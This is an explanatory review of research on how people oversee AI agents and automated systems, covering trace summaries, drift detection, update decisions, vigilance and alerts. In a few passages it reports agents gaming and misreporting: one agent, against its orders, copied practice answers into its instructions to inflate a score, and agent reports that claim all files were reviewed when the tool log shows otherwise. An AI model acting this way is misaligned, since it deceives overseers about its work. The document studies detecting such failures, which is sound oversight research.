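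Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another decided that five of the six relevant recipes were probably enough, which was reasonable for such a low-stakes task. Most found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to follow again after missing a point. Since nobody ran the same jobs without a human overseer, the study can't show how many errors the participants prevented.

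### Flowchart, citations and specification

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished jobs. Eight of its participants had also taken part in the first.

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* design explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wouldn't want guest passes.

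Participants could still see the full trace with all three designs. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where the trace was wrong. With each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
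| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The evidence that the specification looks best is thin. The scores of 39 and 65 per cent on wrong answers represent 9 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design also had its own set of questions, and some sets may have been easier than others. Participants could reply that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted this for both wrong answers in the citation set but for only one in each of the other sets. The extra two minutes people spent with the specification may have helped as much as the checklist did. They turned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

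When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may help explain why the flowchart did badly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A box labelled "read the reviews" shows that the agent opened the reviews, but not whether it understood them. The flowchart did help one participant notice that the agent, when searching for hikes recommended by parents, had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

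Participants, on average, ranked the specification first and the original trace last in overall preference. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking, the original trace came first.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined these ideas in one interface and recruited 12 new participants. The full trace stayed on screen, with important passages highlighted. Below it, each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if this was unknown. A list of assumptions followed. Clicking any item took participants to the relevant text or screenshot. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They could also search the web, and had a soft limit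 of five minutes per answer.

The paper reports the results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
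| Correct judgements of all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the new interface. If the times follow a bell curve, a typical catch with the new interface was faster than about 74 per cent of catches with the ordinary trace. The interval for this first effect includes zero, so the speed-up could be due to chance.

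The effect of 0.18 on accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35, a difference that chance could easily produce. The effect of 0.85 means that participants who missed an error were nearly "quite" confident with the new interface, but between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident with the ordinary trace. A typical miss with the new interface came with more confidence than about 80 per cent of misses with the ordinary trace. The interval for the 0.85 effect only just excludes zero, and the calculation appears to treat repeated judgements by the same person as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

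The averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a hit rate of 54 per cent. Accuracy improved only because they rejected fewer right answers, two with the ordinary trace (a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent) and none with the new interface. The new interface would have saved the clerk some time and a few needless corrections, but it would not have helped the clerk catch more errors.

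Participants' confidence was also less informative with the new interface. With the ordinary trace, their average confidence was 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was a good reason to check again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. A council rule that the clerk should get a second opinion when unsure would have worked better with the ordinary trace.

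Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The researchers had ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, so a tick could appear where the agent had made a mistake. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The arithmetic could be correct even if the agent had used the wrong ticket price. Many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which a clerk with hundreds of jobs to review couldn't do, and this may have made the two interfaces perform more alike.

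### Finding failures and looking up facts

Layered summaries may be more useful to someone who already knows that a job has failed. Sheng and colleagues' tool, DiLLS, shows an agent system's plans and the reasons for revising them, then the actions within each plan, then the original log. It gets some of this information by prompting the agents to assess their own progress. Twelve developers each spent up to 20 minutes on two failed jobs, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log. With DiLLS, they reported an average of 3.67 failures and confidence of 4.50 out of 5, compared with 2.25 and 3.42 with the log.

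The developers found more cases of poor planning and skipped actions with DiLLS, probably because these are hard to see in a log that mixes plans with details. One developer compared the agents' assessment with the details of what they had done and noticed that, after a change of plan, they had found the same article as before, again failed to extract the information and counted this as progress. The clerk would also need access to such details to find out that an apparently completed search had used an old spreadsheet.

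However, every job in the study had a wrong result, so the developers never had to decide whether anything was wrong. The study also had no agreed list of the real failures, so some of the extra failures the developers reported may have been mistaken. With DiLLS, all three developers who examined a case identified the same failure 58 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent with the log. They may have agreed because they were right, or because the display drew their attention to the same places.

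*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people could look up facts in a trace. Eight participants answered questions about two traces, one shown in an existing viewer and the other in AgentGUI, which sorts a trace into an activity feed, a timeline, files and terminal output. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93 per cent correctly instead of 80. Part of the gain in accuracy came from a single score of 50 per cent with the existing viewer. The quiz also told participants where to find the relevant information.

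Looking up a fact is easier than judging a result because people already know what to look for and the answer is in the trace. To judge a result, they have to work out which questions to ask, and the answers may lie outside the trace. In one of the AgentGUI traces, an agent had to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions. Against its orders, it copied the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which then scored 100 per cent on the practice questions and 42 per cent on the test. Someone could look up the practice score quickly and correctly and still believe that the agent had done well. Likewise, the clerk could find out in seconds which date the agent had filtered by, but only if the clerk thought to check.

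The participants were not typical of untrained overseers. The Microsoft studies used technology workers with experience of agents, DiLLS used developers, and Zhao and colleagues describe their small group as rather homogeneous. We can therefore only infer what the results mean for the clerk. Questions about museum passes and films require no AI training, so a lack of it probably doesn't explain the missed errors, and people without it would probably miss them too. They might also find a long trace harder to follow. But knowledge of the task could help, as programming experience seemed to in "Looks Fine to Me". For example, after fifteen years in housing, the clerk might realise that 46 overdue damp reports is too few for a wet November.

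### Showing the process or the requirements

The strongest reason to show the process is that an agent can do harm on the way to a correct result. The clerk's agent could produce a perfect list after emailing every tenant on it by mistake, and a checklist about the list wouldn't cover the emails. The process also shows skipped steps and abandoned plans, and participants in the Microsoft studies found answers hard to interpret without seeing it. One explained that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see if a summary reorders the steps. But showing the process makes a summary longer, and a sensible plan can falsely reassure the reader. Asking the clerk to approve each step would not solve these problems, because people who face constant requests start approving them without reading.

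A list of requirements gives the clerk more specific questions to answer than "Does this look reasonable?" The assumptions can reveal choices the clerk never made, such as counting four weeks from the last update. The specification could also show what the agent had failed to find, whereas one participant felt the other two designs conveyed confidence with little reason for it. But a checklist covers only what somebody thought to include, so every tick on the clerk's checklist could be accurate even if the list omits mould.

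Either kind of summary needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI answers: passages from sources and explanations written by a language model. Both made checking faster, but people who saw the explanations were worse at detecting AI errors. The study didn't involve agents, and its authors call the findings exploratory, but the results are a reason to show the clerk the spreadsheet and its date instead of another paragraph about the search.

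Software can take some of this evidence directly from the trace. Smyth and colleagues used the record of tool calls, not the agent's own report, to establish which files it had opened. A display could do the same and show "31 of 46 files opened" where the agent had written "all files reviewed".

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the trace. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its warnings were correct. When simply asked to look for such claims, the same model found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its warnings were correct. But a tool that compares the report with the trace can miss an error in the spreadsheet itself, and the study didn't test whether the warnings helped people decide when to intervene.

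When an agent replans, the requirements can stay the same, which gives the clerk a fixed standard for judging the result, but the assumptions may change with every new plan. Participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one. For the damp list, one line at the top of the report would be enough: "Database unavailable, used last Friday's spreadsheet."

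## Noticing that a system has changed

An agent that changes its plan can report the change in one line. Most other changes are unannounced, so the overseer has to infer them from figures, examples or single cases.

### Four kinds of change

A system's results can change because it learned from feedback, someone replaced the model, the world changed while the model stayed the same, or something broke. Any of these could raise the clerk's error rate from 4 to 6 per cent, but a rollback would help with only some of them.

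| Kind of change | Example in the housing office | Would undoing the last update help? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | The system learns from closed jobs that damp can wait | Yes, until it relearns from the same jobs |
| Replaced model | The supplier swaps the language model that reads tenants' messages | Only if the supplier still offers the old one |
| Changed environment | A hard frost causes boiler faults that the system has rarely seen | No, the older version has seen even fewer |
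| Abrupt fault | A software error strips the photos from every request | Only if the update caused the error |

The clerk may not know that the supplier has replaced a model. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that companies which host AI models sometimes update them without publishing a list of changes. In its example, a travel assistant is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first, but after an update it occasionally fails to do so. No error message appears, and software that monitors only crashes and slow responses would miss the problem. By the time anyone links the falling customer satisfaction to a pattern, the problem has lasted for weeks.

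*AI Assurance* calls this "model drift". *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* uses "concept drift" for drift caused by a changed environment, and retraining on new cases is a common remedy. The clerk's system relearns every week partly to counter concept drift, but relearning risks causing model drift.

A fixed set of test requests can help the clerk tell whether the model or the conditions around it have changed. If the system ranks the same requests differently from last month, the system has changed. If it ranks them exactly as before while the error rate climbs, the cause is more likely to be the weather, the tenants or the crews. *AI Assurance* recommends running such tests continuously, because a test run only when the council installs an update would miss a change on the supplier's side. The test set can only reveal changes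 that affect the kinds of request it contains.

### When experience becomes misleading

People who work with a system learn where it tends to fail and check those cases. An update can make that knowledge wrong while improving the system overall.

Suppose the clerk knows that the system ranks damp reports badly. The clerk reads every damp report, corrects all the mistakes and leaves the other rankings alone. An update then makes the system much better at ranking damp reports but slightly worse at everything else.

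| Errors in 1,000 requests | Damp (100 requests) | Everything else (900) | All errors | Left after the clerk checks damp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| After the update | 5 | 25 | 30 | 25 |

After the update, the system's error rate falls from 4 to 3 per cent, but more than twice as many errors reach tenants. The clerk is as careful as before, but still chooses which requests to check out of a habit learned from the previous version. A newcomer who checked requests at random would not have to unlearn this habit, so experience with the previous version can be a disadvantage for a while.

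To address this problem, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) proposes that updates should stay compatible with what users have learned. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that one way to do this is to train the new model with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old model didn't make. The penalty would discourage the 15 extra errors outside damp, but it also reduces accuracy somewhat, because the training procedure can no longer accept every change that reduces the total number of errors. The 2020 paper tries to improve this trade-off by tailoring the penalty to each user, with gains that varied widely between users.

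The new version's compatibility with the clerk's habits can be measured only on the cases where the clerk relied on the old version. A council that tells the supplier to minimise the error rate is in effect telling it to ignore those habits.

### The fastest possible detection

We can only say an overseer noticed a change too late if we know how early they could have noticed it. Statisticians have worked this out for a simple case, in which each result is either right or wrong and the error rate jumps from one known value to another.

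The best method in that case is the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which hospitals use to monitor surgeons, among other things. It keeps a running score of the evidence that the error rate has risen. For a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, it works like this:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each error adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693.
3. A correct result is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054.
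4. If the score falls below zero, the test sets it back to zero.
5. If the score reaches a chosen limit, the test raises an alarm.

About 13 correct results cancel one error. While the system is sound, errors come once in 20 jobs on average, so the score keeps dropping back to zero. After the change they come once in ten jobs, and the score tends to climb. Its average gain per job is

0.10 × 0.693 + 0.90 × (−0.054) ≈ 0.0207

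This number is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new and old distributions, a measure of how much evidence of the change one case supplies on average. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the best possible delay as the amount of evidence required divided by the amount that each case supplies. For a limit of one false alarm in γ cases on average, classical theory gives a minimum delay of roughly

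ln(γ) / divergence

If the council will tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 jobs, the formula gives ln(1,000)/0.0207, or about 335 jobs. At 40 jobs a day, that is more than eight working days.

But 335 is much too high for the clerk's purposes. The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, and one in 1,000 jobs isn't rare enough. A test with its limit at a score of ln(1,000), or 6.9, would raise a false alarm only about once in 75,000 sound jobs. A limit of about 2.8 is enough to hold false alarms to one in 1,000, and the test then detects the doubled error rate after about 100 jobs on average. These figures come from an approximation by Reynolds and Stoumbos, one of the methods that *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) suggests for choosing the limit.

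A medical example shows a similar gap. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* simulated a chart designed to detect a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent in the share of babies born in poor condition. The chart raised a false alarm once in 1,730 births and detected the rise after 710. Detection would have taken about 11,400 births according to the simple formula.

The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. All three rows below start from a 5 per cent error rate and allow one false alarm per 1,000 jobs.

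| Error rate rises to | Simple formula | Closer estimate | Working days at 40 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1,200 jobs | 210 jobs | 5 |
| 10% | 335 jobs | 100 jobs | 2½ |
| 20% | 50 jobs | 25 jobs | less than 1 |

The closer estimates are also near the best that any test could do with the same results. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), the cumulative-sum test is exactly optimal for every false-alarm limit, not only very strict ones. This means that no other test under the same limit has a shorter average delay when the change comes at the worst moment, which for the cumulative-sum test is when its score is at zero.

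### Blaming an overseer for delay

Suppose an update on Monday morning doubles the error rate, and the clerk rolls it back on Thursday. On average, the best test would have raised an alarm around midday on Wednesday, about a day before the clerk acted. If the rate had risen only to 7.5 per cent, the best test would have needed the whole week to detect the change, and the system was due to relearn by then. The council could not reasonably blame the clerk for missing that smaller change, however serious its effects on tenants.

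Even for the larger change, the comparison favours the test, which is given the error rates before and after the change, while the clerk knows neither for certain. The test also needs 100 jobs only on average, and will sometimes need many more. One late rollback is therefore weak evidence about an overseer, though a record of many might be strong evidence.

The count also starts only when crews visit jobs ranked by the changed version, and they could take weeks to reach a kind of repair that this version has moved down the list.

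But the benchmark applies only to an overseer who sees just whether each result was right or wrong. An overseer with better evidence can beat it, and a clerk who sees a gas leak reported near the bottom of the list needs only that case to notice a problem. Some signals are much richer than right and wrong results. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimated that, for text a language model writes piece by piece, 33 measurements of each piece supplied about 3.5 units of evidence that the model had begun to make things up. That is about 170 times as much evidence as one repair job supplies of a doubled error rate. The council can speed up detection by accepting more false alarms or putting better evidence on the screen, but telling the clerk to concentrate won't get the delay below the limit.

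### Accepting or rejecting an update

A clerk with a rollback button also has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested which demonstrations help people make that decision.

The agent in the experiment moved around a small grid. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these rules, passed a short quiz and played three games themselves. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and corrected any move they disagreed with.

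The agent changed by switching between policies, not by learning from the corrections. The researchers had trained six policies in advance with different preferences, such as a stronger or weaker aversion to lava. After each round, the software compared policies similar to the current one and picked the one that matched the most corrections the participant had made so far. This could produce a worse agent, because a policy could match the corrections and still play badly elsewhere. The researchers told participants that updates could help or harm.

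Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. Each participant belonged to one of four groups:

- 69 people received only a notice that the agent had changed;
- 62 saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected;
- 76 saw them on a random board;
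- 73 saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The last three groups could accept or reject each update, but for the first group the software always adopted it. The first group's "correct choices" are therefore the updates that helped, which made up 74 per cent when scored on the corrected board and 65 per cent when averaged over 18 different boards. These percentages measure the results of automatic acceptance rather than people's judgement.

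| Correct choices | Same board | Most different board |
|---|---|---|
| Improved updates, scored on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Worsened updates, scored across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

On the corrected board, the group that saw the same board and the group that saw the most different board did about equally well with worsened updates. Across all 18 boards, the group that saw the most different board had a slight advantage with improved updates and a very large one with worsened updates. It accepted 27 per cent of the updates that made the agent worse overall, compared with 58 per cent for the group that saw the same board.

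In signal detection terms, rejecting a worsened update is a hit and rejecting an improved one is a false alarm. The most different board raised the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate, so it helped people tell good updates from bad ones.

Solomon and colleagues take the results as evidence that people tend to assume their feedback helped. This may be part of the explanation, but the same board could also have misled an impartial viewer. If the new policy plays better on that board but worse on most others, a viewer who sees only the demonstration would reasonably accept it. The 42 per cent therefore reflects a poor sample of the agent's behaviour and possibly a bias as well, and the experiment can't separate the two.

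The statistical tests also appear to treat each choice as independent, although each person made up to five, so the evidence for the difference is probably somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0002 indicates.

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the final agent would play another game for a bonus based on the score. Delegation was highest among those who had seen the most different boards. They delegated significantly more often than the random-board group (p = 0.02), but not significantly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the group without a choice (p = 0.078), even though the tests were one-sided. The paper shows the rates in a chart.

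More delegation isn't necessarily better, especially since participants in every group rated the agent below themselves on average. More encouragingly, participants in the most-different-board group who delegated had better agents than those who didn't, a difference not found in the other groups. Participants in that group also ended up with better agents, averaging 9.77 points across the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 with automatic acceptance.

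Participants' opinions of the demonstrations would have misled the designers. Overall satisfaction was about the same in the three groups that saw a demonstration, and people rated the same board highest for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

For the housing office, the same board corresponds to a replay of the cases the clerk corrected last week, and the most different board to a request that the old and new versions rank very differently. The council would struggle to copy the method exactly, because the researchers knew the value of every ball and could calculate which board produced the largest difference in score. Anyone who can do that on a representative set of boards can also calculate which policy is better, without a person to judge. The council can easily find the requests on which two versions disagree, but it needs the clerk to say which ranking is right.

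### An unannounced change of model

Participants in the gridworld study knew the system had been updated. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice a change without being told.

In one study, 252 online participants tried to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight searches, a face-recognition model returned a ranked list of similar faces, and participants looked through it for the person in the photograph. The software chose at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. The newer model was clearly better at the task and returned far fewer faces, an average of 20 instead of 378. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. A comparison screen showed them the number of results, the waiting time and their own accuracy ratings for both searches.

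Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.87 per cent of 1,764 comparisons. They reported a change in 57 per cent of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 62 per cent of those where it had stayed the same.

Participants answered "different" about six times in ten whether or not the model had changed. The paper describes them as better at identifying changes than at noticing that a model had stayed the same, but this reflects a lenient criterion (a tendency to answer "different"), not ability. Their d′ was −0.12, or practically zero. Answering "different" every time would have been correct in about 56 per cent of cases.

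Participants noticed the difference in quality. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the newer model's accuracy at 34 on average and the older one's at 18. They also spent 17 seconds less per search with the newer model and scrolled through 12 fewer results. But they didn't connect these differences with a change of model. Each search used a different photograph, except for one that was repeated, so a bad list of results could have come from a worse model or a difficult face.

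Differences in the number of results and the waiting time had no detectable effect on whether participants reported a change. The waiting time was often a false clue because the researchers had manipulated it. The screen showed the number of results, which was a very good clue, but participants had no reason to know what it meant.

Believing that the model had changed also made little difference to what participants did. They scrolled through two more results on average, but spent no more time and compared no more faces. The study gave them no way to switch back or report a problem, so it didn't test whether they would intervene. It was also short, and someone who had used one model for months might recognise a new one more easily.

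Mohanty and colleagues then asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website to try both models for two weeks, this time with a button labelled to show which was new. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. The users knew which model was new but did not always know how it differed. Some thought it was faster, although both took the same time, and one suspected that it could read words written on the photographs. A clerk who is told only that there is a "new version" has to work out what has changed and may get it wrong.

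### Decline that people could see

People can notice a change in accuracy if they can check every output. Participants could do this in the image-recognition experiment in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, because the system drew boxes around faces and anyone could see whether a box was in the right place. For different participants, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80 per cent or fell from 90 to 70 per cent. Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images, but the timing of the errors varied.

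Afterwards, participants rated how the system had changed. Ratings were highest among those who had seen it improve, lower among those who had seen no change, and lowest among those who had seen it decline, and all the differences were significant. The gap between improvement and no change was 1.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 between no change and decline, even though accuracy had moved by the same amount in each direction. This would fit a tendency to expect improvement, though the study wasn't designed to test for one.

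The change was fairly easy to notice in this task. Each image gave about seven times as much evidence of the drop in accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent as each repair job gives of a rise in errors from 5 to 10 per cent. The researchers also excluded four people who often misjudged whether the system was right, and asked the rest directly whether it had changed.

Half the design tested the effect of correcting the system. Whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, participants who moved the boxes themselves and believed the system was learning from them trusted it less, and estimated its accuracy as lower, than those who only marked images as right or wrong. The paper suggests that making corrections made the errors more memorable. A clerk who corrects many rankings may likewise think the system is worse than it is and roll back harmless updates. However, correcting the system did not detectably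 change how well participants perceived the direction of change in accuracy.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

Outside the laboratory, overseers rarely have a clear answer to check against, and nobody warns them to look for a change. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) came closer to those conditions in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Their participants received advice on one patient at a time and had no summary display, so the study is evidence about professionals who check single cases.

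The 48 participants, all described in the paper as physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers had told them that the system was 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its advice so that it was right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

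Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten cases to 58 per cent in the last ten. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the system's advice, a measure known as cognitive forcing, but this did not help. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so they would have done better in the last three blocks if they had ignored the system.

In response to an open question after the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 did. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

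Participants could not fairly be expected to notice the first decline straight away. They never learned the right answers, so their main clue was how often the system disagreed with them. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80 per cent of the sounds, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the system's. The two would disagree in 26 per cent of the first ten cases, 44 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third and 80 per cent of the last. By the measure used for the cumulative-sum test, the second and third blocks together would provide about 2 units of evidence of a decline, which is still inconclusive. The last block alone would provide more than 6. Participants may have had no way to avoid missing the earlier decline, but most also missed the collapse in the last block.

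Participants were better at overriding wrong advice than at noticing that the system had changed. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so participants had to override the system to answer correctly. They did so in 58 per cent of cases, but only 37.5 per cent of participants said, even when asked, that the system had become less reliable. Many seem to have treated each disagreement as a separate difficult case.

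Some participants may also have blamed themselves. Those who classified each sound first lost confidence in their own unaided judgement before they lost trust in the system, although their accuracy did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led people to doubt themselves first.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than the treating doctor to spot such failures, using tools that track changes across many patients. For some malfunctions, this is a good argument for a summary display. A count of how often doctors disagreed with the system in each block would have risen sharply by the end. The experiment doesn't show whether the doctors would have acted on this count.

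### Do people assume that an update is an improvement?

The studies do not support a general rule that people assume updates are improvements. The best evidence for such a rule is that gridworld participants accepted 58 per cent of harmful updates when they saw the same board again. Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. But the face-recognition participants reported more changes than had occurred, and they rated the better model higher without knowing which it was. Participants in the image study noticed a decline. Ahn and colleagues found that trust grew as people saw a system perform well but dropped after a case where relying on it backfired.

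Trust can also respond differently to improvement and decline. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* drew on earlier results to predict that trust would gradually fall as a system became less reliable, but would not rise as an initially unreliable system improved. If the prediction is right, some overseers will keep distrusting a system long after an update has fixed it.

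The results are easier to understand if we separate three steps: noticing worse outputs, attributing them to a change in the system, and responding. People often notice worse outputs when the outputs are easy to check. Attributing them to a change in the system is harder, because a difficult case, a wet week or the person's own mistake can explain the same results. The photograph study found no ability to recognise a change, and most of the doctors did not report one. There is little research on how people respond. Only the gridworld experiment let people reject a change, and participants were told about every one.

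The clerk would probably benefit most from help at the second step. Each Monday, the screen could show a notice that the system has relearned, along with the ten current requests that the old and new versions rank most differently, without identifying which version produced which ranking. If the clerk preferred the old ranking for eight of the ten, that would be a good reason to investigate before rolling back the update. The ten would be unusual by design, so they could not show whether the update had made the whole list worse.

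## Attention, alarms and controls in live monitoring

A Monday notice listing ten disputed requests helps only if the clerk opens it before the crews set off. Someone who reads a summary afterwards can choose when to read it, go back over it and look up anything unclear. A live display keeps changing while the overseer decides, and for most of the day it shows nothing wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society primer by Passi and Singh, distinguishes three practices in overseeing AI agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. The primer is based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

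An overseer watching live can prevent harm that an audit could only record afterwards, but has to be looking at the right moment. Suppose the clerk watches six systems in turn, for ten minutes each. If a fault starts at a random time, the clerk will take about 21 minutes on average to reach the right screen. If the fault causes its damage after 15 minutes, the clerk will be in time for only 42 per cent of faults, even with perfect attention and judgement.

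Some faults do harm faster than any person can respond. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a study of missed failures and false alarms in which automation seemed better suited to handling a failure when time was critical, and a person seemed better suited in most other cases. The council could therefore let software hold back a suspicious batch of jobs and leave the clerk to decide what happens to it.

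### Watching for rare faults

People who watch for occasional signals detect fewer of them as time goes on. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, and Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to laboratory work Mackworth published in 1948. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15.

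Long sessions tire people whatever they are doing, so a good experiment on watching for rare events has to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of time spent working. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, did this with 21 university students. Dots moved along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen and normally turned away before reaching it. If a dot kept going, participants had about 0.4 seconds to press a button before it hit the object. They worked in blocks of just under two minutes, each with 32 relevant dots. In one version of the task, 16 of these dots failed to turn away, and in the other only two did. Participants spent roughly half an hour on each version.

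| Faults missed | First block | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 faults in 32 dots | 29% | about 17%, from the fifth block on |
| 2 faults in 32 dots | 40% | 76% in the last block |

People improved when faults were frequent and got worse when they were rare, although both versions lasted equally long. The figures for rare faults are imprecise because each block had only 42 of them, two for each of 21 people. People missed about 17 of the 42 at the start and 32 (76 per cent) at the end. Even so, the evidence for a difference between the versions held from the fourth block onwards. A late press counted as a miss, so some of these people noticed the fault but responded too slowly. The clerk has hours to respond rather than 0.4 seconds, and would probably miss a smaller share than 76 per cent.

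Rare faults are easier to miss even in a short watch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. This is the *low-prevalence effect*. Some of it is reasonable, since under the payoff formula an overseer should demand more evidence when faults are rare. But for baggage screeners and housing clerks, missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm, so they should miss fewer faults than they would if the two mistakes were equally bad.

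The remedy for declining detection depends on whether people become less sensitive to the signal over time or raise their criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they report it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes recent arguments that much of the decline comes from a higher criterion, driven by motivation and effort, rather than from lost sensitivity. If so, feedback and a clear statement of how bad a miss is should help, and a rest may do little. The question is still open partly because, as *Beyond detection rate* points out, common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity or criterion reliably. Faint signals may well be different. In an earlier experiment that Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues describe, detection fell over ten minutes from 97 to 93 per cent for high-contrast targets, but from 95 to 83 per cent for low-contrast ones.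 A slow drift in an error rate is more like a low-contrast target.

### Coming back after an interruption

Hardly anyone who oversees an AI system does only that. A clerk who oversees one also answers the phone, for example. In "Looks Fine to Me" (Dissanayake et al.), one interviewee described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

Even very short interruptions cause mistakes. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and David Hambrick had people carry out a fixed sequence of small steps and occasionally interrupted them. Interruptions of about 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions of about 4.4 seconds tripled it. Checking an alert is also a sequence of steps: reading the figure, finding the group behind it, opening some cases and comparing them with last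 week's. A clerk who takes a call halfway through may come back thinking they have already done the comparison.

Longer absences add a second problem. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) draws on Bainbridge to explain that people who return to an automated system after attending to something else no longer know what the situation requires. A display can leave the clerk less to reconstruct by marking what has changed since the last visit ("since 10.40: one alert, 31 jobs dispatched") and keeping a half-finished check open where the clerk left it. This suggestion follows from the experiments, but none of them tested it.

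### Alerts as a second detector

An alert spares the clerk from watching all the time. It is also a detector, with a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a threshold. Its usefulness depends on how common the fault is, which the person who set the threshold may not have known.

Suppose a detector that raises an alert for 1 per cent of sound cases also catches 80 per cent of faulty ones.

| Faulty cases among 10,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
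|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 19% |
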